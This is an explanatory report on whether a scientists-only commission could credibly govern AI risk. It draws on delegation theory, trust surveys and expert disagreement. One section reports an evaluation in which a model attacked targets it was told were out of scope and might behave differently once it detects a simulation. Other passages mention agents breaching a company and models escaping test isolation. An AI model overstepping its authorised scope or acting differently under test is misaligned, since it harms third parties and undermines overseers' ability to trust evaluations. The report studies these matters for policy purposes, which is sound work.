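# Whether a scientists-only commission can credibly govern AI risk

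## What a scientists-only commission is and what governing AI risk requires

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write software, operate other programs and work for long stretches without a person watching each step. A criminal may use these abilities to break into a company's network, or a system may break into something nobody asked it to touch while doing an ordinary task. Someone has to decide how much of this risk society will accept, and one suggestion is to leave that decision to the people who understand the technology.

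A scientists-only commission is one whose voting members are all scientists or engineers. Elected politicians, political appointees and career officials have no vote, though the commission might hire officials as staff or invite a minister to give evidence. Whether it could govern AI risk, and whether anyone would believe and obey it, depends on who counts as a scientist, what powers the commission has, and what governing a risk involves.

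### Who counts as a scientist

In this report, a scientist or engineer is a person whose main work is research or technical design. A policymaker is an elected politician, or a person appointed by one, who has authority to choose public policy. A career civil servant is a government employee, hired on merit, who stays in post when governments change. For example, a minister who decides that a country will have an AI law is a policymaker, and the official who drafts the law and still administers it under the next minister is a career civil servant.

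The definition is based on a person's work because a degree is a poor guide to who is a scientist. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, graduated in engineering from the University of Pennsylvania in 1988, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. He then went to law school and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. A rule that required only a technical degree would make him eligible, though presumably nobody who wants scientists in charge means to include him.

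Government scientists are harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In 2024 AISI introduced Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist, a post that makes him both a scientist and a state employee. He belongs on the commission if the point of exclusion is to keep out people who don't understand the technology, but not if it is to keep out people who answer to a minister. The strict definition bars permanent government scientists along with all other permanent officials. This is a drawback, because government scientists have done some of the most detailed public testing of advanced models.

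The same definition lets in scientists whom many people would want to keep out. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models (the most capable systems of the day) signed an open letter calling for a new approach to regulating automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). One was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who was a researcher before he ran a company. A commission drawn from that list could contain no politicians, but every member's employer would stand to gain or lose by its decisions. The members would therefore have a conflict of interest, which is a financial or professional tie that could bias their judgment or reasonably appear to. Excluding officials doesn't remove that conflict, so a scientists-only commission would need a separate rule for company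 staff.

### Advice and orders

A scientists-only commission could be advisory or regulatory. If it only reported and made recommendations, it would not be unusual, since governments have long consulted expert committees. A commission with legal power to make rules, give orders or impose penalties would be much bolder, because no politician or official would have a vote on how it used that power over companies and citizens.

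AISI's role is largely advisory. When it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" and offered it to decision makers as data (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). AISI also needs others' consent to test models, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

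An agency that relies on companies' consent to test their models may not get access. In September 2026 AISI told members of Parliament that it had not received Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, for testing before release. No safety agency outside the United States had received it either, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*. The Trump administration also blocked American companies for a time from giving AISI early access to models. It lifted the block on 11 October, CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. A regulator with a statutory right to inspect could at least have demanded the model as a condition of selling it in Britain. AISI had no such power, and more eminent scientists on its staff would not have given it any.

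### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2003) studied how science feeds into environmental and development policy. Their paper, *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, examines why some scientific assessments change what governments do while others are ignored, and proposes three tests. An assessment is credible if its evidence and arguments are technically adequate, relevant (the paper uses "salient") if it meets the needs of decision-makers, and legitimate if those affected see the process as unbiased, respectful of their differing values and fair to opposing views. When a body makes decisions as well as informing people, its legitimacy also depends on whether those affected accept that it was entitled to decide.

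A body can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a panel produces a flawless study of how often a model misbehaves, but delivers it two years after the company has withdrawn the model. The study would be credible but too late to be useful. Or suppose the panel is both quick and accurate, but all its members come from American and British laboratories. The Indian government might accept every number in the report and still deny that the panel has any right to tell Indian firms what they may build.

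Cash and colleagues also argued that credibility, relevance and legitimacy pull against each other, so raising one usually lowers the others. A panel that includes ministries, companies and campaigners may gain legitimacy but lead outside scientists to suspect that it bargained over its findings. A scientists-only commission tries to gain credibility by excluding these groups. It risks losing legitimacy, and also relevance, because none of its members knows what a minister can actually do. How large these losses would be for AI is an open question, since the 2003 study drew its evidence from other fields.

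### The four tasks in one example

Governing a risk involves four tasks: establishing the facts, deciding how much risk to accept, making that decision binding, and carrying it out. Establishing the facts is mostly risk assessment, which means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk management means deciding what to do about the harm, including how much of it to accept.

AISI tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises, told it which targets it was allowed to attack, and watched whether it attacked anything else. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. The researchers also switched off the filters OpenAI normally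 uses to block this kind of activity. In 29.2% of runs, Astra took an unrequested attack on an outside software project to its final stage. The figure was 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The 29.2% figure depends on many choices about how to measure the behaviour. Souly and colleagues used a language model to write a hundred scenarios, with guidance on what sort of situation tends to bring the behaviour out, so the figure is not the rate at which Astra attacks strangers in everyday use. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most trouble in early testing, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed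 was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. They name as their main limitation that the model may behave differently once it detects a simulation. Some runs also reached their time limit before the model had got past the early stages, so longer runs might have given a higher figure. Scientists are the right people to debate these questions, and a minister's opinion on how to score the transcripts would add nothing.

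More runs would not show whether 29.2%, or 4 in 49, is too high. That depends on how much damage a real attack would do, what benefits the model brings, who bears the loss if the filters fail, and how far one is willing to trust the filters. Souly and colleagues call the behaviour concerning, which is a small step from measuring into judging, and they recommend stronger isolation and monitoring. But OpenAI made the judgment that counted for the release. After examining Astra's hacking abilities, it concluded that the model met the "critical" threshold in its own scheme, and it set out what its safeguards had to achieve during development and before deployment. (OpenAI was judging what Astra is able to do, whereas AISI had measured what Astra tends to do, so neither finding settles the other.) The company wrote the threshold, applied it, and decided which protections would be enough. Even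 if its engineers got every fact right, they were choosing a level of risk for people who had no part in the choice.

A legal order would turn a judgment like that into a duty. It might forbid companies from testing a model with Astra's abilities on a machine connected to the internet, and fine those that did. AISI has no power to issue such an order. Nor can the accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 impose one, because it is voluntary and, as CNA noted, has no formal enforcement mechanism. The European Union does have binding legislation, the AI Act, which its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Whether or not she is right, she is relying on a law that elected politicians passed. Scientists can draft the technical clauses of such a law but have no power to enact it.

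Enforcement comes after the order and lasts much longer. Inspectors have to check that the test machines have no outside connection, clerks have to log incident reports and chase the missing ones, and lawyers have to take a company to court and win. So far the Astra findings have led mainly to advice. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warning that the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. He also advised organisations to take steps such as fixing known weaknesses within hours instead of days. Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer in a government agency, needed both technical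 knowledge and an official post to make this contribution, so a scientists-only commission would have had trouble deciding whether to let him vote.

### Why the question is live

In October 2026 the US government and a large group of scientists gave very different answers about who should be in charge of AI. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (his preferred name for AI is super intelligence) to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other named members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026).

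All four are politically appointed policymakers, not career civil servants, and none is an AI researcher. Michael's title includes "research and engineering", but Mint describes him as a law graduate who was Uber's chief business officer. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal role. In that respect it resembles an advisory body, but its members have legal power through their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate and sue companies. The Force is nearly the opposite of the scientists-only commission, because its members have plenty of authority and little expertise in AI.

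On 13 October, scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models capable of cyberattacks. The news agency RTTNews, in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. According to the technology site iXBT, in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), University of Toronto professor David Lie said that fears about models breaking out of isolation during tests had directly prompted the letter. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents as engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to human existence.

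The letter is the most prominent recent call by scientists for a new oversight body, but it does not propose a scientists-only commission. The signatories want the body set up "in consultation with governments and a wide range of both AI and cybersecurity experts", and their three recommendations do not reserve its votes for scientists. The body would also have modest powers. It would standardise good practice, keep a register of containment failures, and receive incident reports that would eventually become public. The only compulsory part is the requirement that companies file these reports, which only governments can impose.

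Other proposals and existing bodies are looser still, or give scientists less power. One politician, Canada's AI minister Evan Solomon, has discussed an "international technology stability council". The United Nations' scientific panel on AI only advises, and on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the reports while governments approve the summaries. No prominent sponsor seems to back a commission that governs AI risk and gives votes only to scientists. This strict version is still worth examining because many people share the intuition behind it, and the looser proposals don't settle how far to act on that intuition.

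Governments may have to decide fairly soon who can sit on a body that oversees AI. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he wanted leaders of the Group of 20 major economies to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. If that agreement creates such a body, the negotiators will have to set its membership rules.

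## The case for keeping politicians and officials out

The most familiar reason for keeping politicians off an AI commission is that they don't understand AI. The journalist Alan Rusbridger argues in Prospect (2026) that legislators have struggled to understand technology for years, and he draws most of his evidence from congressional hearings. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could stay in business without charging its users, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran advertisements. At another hearing that year, Representative Steve King pressed the head of Google about offensive language on an iPhone, which Google doesn't make. Rusbridger also asked two chatbots how many legislators had the background to question AI companies about their work. ChatGPT named one of the 650 members of the House of Commons, Allison Gardner, who has a doctorate in computational biology.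 Claude named four members of Congress.

Two chatbot answers are too small a sample to judge legislators by, and people remember those hearings because they went badly. Still, probably few legislators could check AISI's method of scoring a simulated cyberattack. Suleyman and Schmidt (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, complained of lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of what AI is and how fast it is developing. They also warned against over-regulation, and both had some interest in that warning because Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

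Ignorance alone doesn't justify excluding politicians, though. Ministers don't know how to design bridges either, so they ask engineers. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted only a panel "staffed and led by computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats". It would tell governments what AI can do but make no policy proposals, which they thought would protect it from conflicts of interest. Anyone who wants scientists to decide rather than just inform has to show that advice would arrive too late, that politicians would have reasons to ignore it, or that it would lose too much content before reaching them.

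The knowledge argument is even weaker against career officials, because some of them are experts. Rusbridger recalls that before the 2008 crash, regulators understood financial derivatives no better than members of Parliament did. But when Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance in 2013, the people who understood it were officials inside GCHQ and the NSA, the British and American electronic intelligence agencies. A better reason to deny officials votes is that they often take instructions from ministers, so politicians without votes of their own might control the officials' votes.

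### Speed and political pressure

Rusbridger points out that, twenty years after Facebook's public launch, legislators are still arguing about whether and how to regulate social media. They have less time to decide about AI. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage of AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, so a parliament that held hearings on that result might reasonably have decided that no law was necessary. Two models later, GPT-6 Astra's results would have forced it to start again. A standing commission could change its rules after each test, but so could a minister with emergency powers from parliament, or a regulator run by officials. The need for speed is a reason to give somebody standing authority, but scientists' only advantage here is that they would need less briefing.

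Political pressure is a stronger reason to keep politicians and officials out. A government that allows a new model onto the market can hope for investment and perhaps a military advantage before the next election. If it blocks the model and prevents a disaster, voters see only the lost investment. Competition between countries adds to the temptation to approve the model, because a government that restrains its own companies may give a rival the lead. Rusbridger claims that for President Trump AI is all about beating China and pleasing the stock market. One line from a hostile commentator doesn't prove how the administration makes decisions, but a more thoughtful president would face much the same incentives. Political pressure can also lead to too much restriction, since a minister might ban harmless research after a frightening incident to look decisive.

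Commissioners who never face voters could resist both kinds of pressure if politicians can't overrule or sack them. An advisory panel has little such protection. In 2025, for example, the US health secretary dismissed all the government's vaccine advisers. Supporters of exclusion therefore need a model with more legal independence, most obviously the central bank.

### The central bank analogy

Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2%, and employers and unions agree wages on that basis. Shortly before an election, the government can gain by cutting interest rates. Prices rise faster than the agreed wages, so hiring becomes cheaper and unemployment falls for a while. Employers and unions eventually learn to expect this and build higher inflation into the next wage deal, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Economists call this problem time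 inconsistency. The best policy to promise is no longer the best to carry out once people have relied on the promise. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) recounts Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to give monetary policy to an independent central banker who is averse to inflation and whom politicians can't overrule afterwards.

A promise to restrict AI could fail in the same way. A government might announce that it will block any model able to break into well-defended networks. A company might then finish such a model after spending billions of dollars, with customers waiting and a foreign competitor a few weeks behind. Blocking the model would cause large losses immediately, while the benefit of keeping the promise would be spread over many years. If companies expect the government to give in, they have less reason to pay for safeguards. A commission that no minister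 could overrule would make the promise believable. This argument would apply even if every minister were an expert in machine learning.

However, central banks have a narrower job than the one proposed for the commission. British politicians choose the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets the interest rate that it thinks will achieve it. AI has no such agreed target, so scientists on a commission would have to choose the goal as well as the means. Anyone can also check the monthly inflation figures to see whether the bank is missing its target, but if no AI catastrophe happened, it would be hard to tell whether the commission had prevented one or had been lucky.

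Time inconsistency has not usually been enough to persuade countries to give up political control. Alesina and Tabellini point out that it also affects taxation and public spending, yet societies almost never hand these to independent officials. The central banker is their leading example of a "bureaucrat", their word for a senior unelected official. The analogy with central banks supports keeping politicians away from individual decisions but gives no reason to bar officials.

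### When to hand over a decision

Economists have a standard model for deciding when to give a choice to an expert. Suppose a minister has to set a safety standard *x* between 0 (companies may release anything) and 1 (they may release nothing). The right standard, *s*, depends on how dangerous the AI models are, which she doesn't know. Her loss is the squared error, (*x* − *s*)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss.

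If the minister decides alone, her best choice is the average value of *s*, and her expected loss is the variance *V*. When every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, she chooses 0.5 and *V* is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Suppose an expert knows *s* exactly but would like the standard to be *s* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. He is more cautious than the minister if *b* is positive and more permissive if it is negative. If she lets him decide, the error is *b* and her loss is *b*². She should therefore delegate whenever *b*² is smaller than *V*, which in this example means a bias of less than about 0.29 in either direction. With a bias of 0.1, her loss is only 0.01, so she should delegate. A bias of 0.35 raises the loss to 0.1225, and she would do better to guess.

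Real experts don't know *s* exactly. If some variance *r* remains after they study the evidence, the loss from delegation is *b*² + *r*. For example, if scientists can remove half of the minister's uncertainty, *r* is about 0.042. With a bias of 0.1, the total loss is then 0.052, which is still less than 0.083, but the largest bias worth tolerating falls from 0.29 to about 0.20. Rusbridger quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". If the people who build the models don't understand them, *r* is probably not small.

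Supporters of exclusion would reject the assumption, used so far, that the minister wants exactly what the public wants. If electoral pressure makes her 0.2 too permissive, the public's loss from her uninformed choice is *V* plus 0.2², or 0.1233. Even a fully informed expert with a bias of 0.35 would do very slightly better, with a loss of 0.1225. Handing the decision to scientists can therefore be justified even if they aren't neutral, as long as their bias and remaining uncertainty together do less harm than the politician's bias and ignorance.

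### Why not just take advice?

If the minister asks the expert for *s* and then chooses for herself, she keeps the final say but may not get his full knowledge, because a biased expert has a reason to exaggerate. If *s* is 0.5 and his bias is 0.1, he would report 0.6, hoping that she will adopt it. She knows this and marks his figure down, so he would have to report an even higher one, and she can soon learn nothing from precise numbers.

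*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges *s* lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two ranges, below 0.3 and above it, and the minister responds by setting the standard at 0.15 or 0.65. When *s* is exactly 0.3 the expert wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two standards, so he doesn't care which she picks. For any lower *s* he prefers 0.15 and for any higher *s* he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie about the range. The minister's expected loss is about 0.031, which is much lower than if she guessed but three times what it would be if she let him decide. As the bias grows the advice becomes less useful, and above 0.25 it conveys nothing.

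The table gives the minister's expected loss when the expert knows *s* exactly and the advice is as informative as it can be.

| Expert's bias | Expert decides | Minister takes advice | Minister decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In this example, delegation is better whenever advice is worth having. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that delegating to a better-informed person beats consulting him unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. This counts against the natural compromise of a commission whose decisions the minister can block. But Dessein also identified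 cases in which it is best to give control to an intermediary who is neither the original decision-maker nor the expert. A career official who consults scientists could fill that role, but a scientists-only rule would forbid it.

Advice can also fail because nobody expects it to matter. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes an equilibrium in which the minister ignores the experts and the experts, knowing this, don't bother to find anything out. Neither side can fix this by changing only its own behaviour. Delegating the decision to the experts removes the problem because their choice takes effect.

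Advice works much better when the minister has only two options than when she chooses on a sliding scale. *Optimally Biased Expertise* explains that on a scale, any disagreement gives her a reason to adjust the recommendation a little. With only two options, she can't. Suppose she must either allow a model or block it, and would want to block it if *s* is above 0.5, while more cautious scientists would block it above 0.4. When they recommend blocking, *s* is between 0.4 and 1 and averages 0.7, so she should follow them. When they recommend release, *s* is below 0.4, so she should follow them then too. Advice then leads to the same decisions as delegation, and the minister keeps the power to refuse. Many decisions about AI are closer to this than to a choice on a scale, such as whether a company may release a particular model.

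The argument that politicians should hand AI over because it is so uncertain depends on the kind of uncertainty. In the simple model, a larger *V* favours delegation, but only because the bias stays fixed while the stakes rise. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2023), disagreement grows with the size of the response, because the decision-maker bears the cost of responding and the expert doesn't. Scaling up the whole range of outcomes then lowers the value of both advice and delegation, and Deimen and Szalay confirm in the July 2024 version that it doesn't change which is better. Advice in particular becomes less valuable when the extremes of the distribution are stretched far more than its middle. AI may well be like that, if most failures lose a company a day's work and a rare one shuts down a power grid. But supporters of delegation would have to show this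 about AI rather than point to uncertainty in general.

The basic model leaves out a good deal. In it, the minister knows the expert's bias in advance, there is one expert rather than a committee that disagrees, and everyone obeys whoever chooses *x*. A standard set too high is exactly as bad as one set too low by the same amount, which is hard to believe when one of the errors might be irreversible. The model also treats the right standard as a fact to be discovered, whereas the political theorist Robert Dahl objected to rule by experts partly because such choices involve moral judgment.

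### Which tasks suit politicians

Alesina and Tabellini asked how a society should divide tasks between elected politicians and senior officials if both care mainly about their careers. In their model, results depend on ability plus effort, and outsiders can't see how much each contributed. Officials want to look able to their professional peers, who may offer them their next job. Politicians want results good enough for re-election and gain nothing from exceeding that threshold.

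This difference matters most when ability varies widely from person to person. A good result is then strong evidence of ability, so the official works harder to produce one. The politician works less, because her re-election depends more on her ability and less on her effort. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are better suited to technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or in which nobody can be sure that the person in charge has the right abilities. Peers can also judge technical work better than voters.

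Dividing money is more complicated. A politician sharing a cake among three voters needs only two votes, so she gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An official with a clear instruction to share equally has no such motive. As evidence that this can work, Alesina and Tabellini cite Stuti Khemani's 2005 comparison of two Indian bodies that distributed money to the states. The non-political Finance Commission followed principles of fairness more closely than the Planning Commission, which included politicians. But if nobody can write down in advance what a fair division is, an official's choice may be arbitrary, and cautious voters would prefer the politician. Politicians never want to give up this power, because it helps them win elections.

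An earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* has a longer list of tasks better suited to politicians: those where the public may change its mind, where a good policy has to compensate the losers, and where small but powerful interests have little at stake. By these criteria, deciding whether a model is safe enough to release looks like a job for officials, because the decision is technical and open to time inconsistency, and a few rich companies have a great deal to gain from it. A decision that puts thousands of people out of work looks more like a job for politicians, because somebody has to compensate those people out of taxes.

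In this model, a scientist with a vote on a regulatory commission would count as a "bureaucrat", and so would a career regulator with a law degree. The paper gives no reason except ability to prefer one to the other. The career incentive could also go wrong in AI. A central banker protects her reputation by keeping inflation low, but an AI commissioner's best job offer might come from a company he regulates, and that company might not value strictness.

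### What the public wants from scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country's average was low. People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness to others' views lowest, at 3.33. While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most of them were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to what other people think. A scientists-only commission would draw on the competence that people trust most in scientists, but it would exclude outsiders who might reassure people who think scientists don't listen.

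A little over half of respondents also agreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy, while about a quarter were neutral and 21% disagreed. A similar share, 23%, opposed scientists advocating particular policies. These results may overstate support, because almost all the interviews were online and the samples in some countries probably contained too many educated people, who were more likely than others to want scientists involved. Conservatives and people on the right were less likely to want this, which would matter to a commission that needed compliance from all political sides.

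None of these answers shows that people want scientists to decide. Someone who wants scientists "more involved" may want a minister to listen to them more carefully and then take responsibility herself. Another result gives some support to those who would exclude politicians. At country level, Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and trust in the national government, and they suggest that people in countries with high inequality may regard scientists as an honest alternative to corrupt elites. But people can trust scientists more than politicians and still want a vote on what politicians do. To separate trust in scientists from a wish for them to decide, pollsters would have to ask whether scientists should be able to block a model that the elected government wants to allow.

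The survey also defined scientists broadly, as people who study "nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things". *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* objects that such surveys treat all scientific occupations alike, and examines how willing people are to let each type influence the handling of social problems. A respondent who was thinking of her doctor when she answered in 2023 may feel differently about a former OpenAI engineer.

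## How far scientists agree about AI risk, and who pays them

Handing a decision to scientists helps only if they know much more than the minister about what to decide. They usually do on narrow questions. For example, two laboratories could rerun AISI's simulated attacks on GPT-6 Astra, compare results and work out why they differed. But no test can show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and well-qualified researchers' estimates range from zero to near certainty.

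### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round it emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and it analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%.

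Half of the researchers gave answers far from that median, with a quarter saying 1% or less and another quarter saying 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

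AI Impacts also asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace than today's, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A reader's comment under Hanania's article objects that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. That may be true of the decision to do something, but twelve commissioners picked at random from the researchers surveyed would probably still disagree about the first rule they had to write.

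The survey has some weaknesses. Nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. They answered in December 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

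The answers also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median was 62% for a much smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

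Another group of experts seems more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study (a survey in several rounds) of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, a minister might expect a catastrophe before the next election if she consulted only this group, but think she had more time if she consulted the other panel.

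Researchers also disagree about timing. The Institute's panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's forecast as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and the same chance that it comes after 2065. AI Impacts got a median of 2042 when it asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when it asked when they could take over every occupation, although the two events sound nearly the same. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc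 al AI*, 22% said that AGI already existed, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. A commission would want emergency rules if it believed AGI had arrived, but could spend years on consultation if it expected AGI in 2050.

Even a single expert is usually unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the panel's forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and found that each made up roughly half. A government that appointed only one expert would therefore seem to have halved its uncertainty, when the disagreement between experts would still exist and the government would just not hear it.

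Scientists do agree on some things. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, and 83% were seriously concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread. So a scientists-only commission might quickly agree on what to study. It would have more trouble agreeing on how likely the worst outcomes are, which it would need to know before banning anything.

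### The persuasion tournament

Perhaps experts disagree because they have never had to listen to one another, and months of meetings on a commission would bring them closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar between June and October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other fields with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part in four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

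*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. On extinction caused by AI, the two groups differed by roughly a factor of ten. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that the largest disagreement was about AI, and that beliefs barely converged over months of debate. They call this puzzling because the participants had a reason to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words.

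The tournament ended just before ChatGPT was released, and participants today would have far more evidence to discuss. But its participants were better placed to agree than most commissions are, because nobody's budget or job depended on the result. Commissioners who can't agree about a fact can vote on it, but the outcome will then depend on who was appointed.

Seats could instead go to the people with the best forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists, as one of the tournament's aims, finding out whether accuracy on short-run questions goes with any particular view of the long run. A good record would be a reason to listen to someone about next year's models, but it would be weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody has had the chance to predict that correctly.

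### Choosing the members

Choosing the most eminent scientists doesn't solve the problem either, because they also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models which could evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both men, at 0%. The same list has Hinton at about 50%, so even one expert's estimate can depend on when he gives it and what period it covers. A government that wanted a Turing Award winner to chair its commission could therefore choose one with almost any view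 of the risk and still claim to be following the science.

Less famous scientists also disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other expect advanced systems to develop their own drives, including self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents rated the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

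A commission of nine such safety researchers and three industry staff would average about 2.1, or disagreement with the claim. With nine industry staff and three safety researchers, it would average about 3.1, or roughly neutral. Every member of both commissions would be a qualified scientist or engineer. The exact numbers are uncertain, because only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers and most of those came from a single fellowship programme, but the gap between the groups is large.

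A neutral-looking entry requirement could have the same effect. The least concerned people in Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The most concerned people knew slightly less about standard machine learning. A test on the safety literature would therefore favour worried candidates, while a test on engineering would favour relaxed ones. The correlation doesn't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments.

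### How many opinions a panel contains

In a large panel, individual mistakes cancel out only if members make different ones. If everyone trained in the same few departments and reads the same papers, they may all make the same mistakes.

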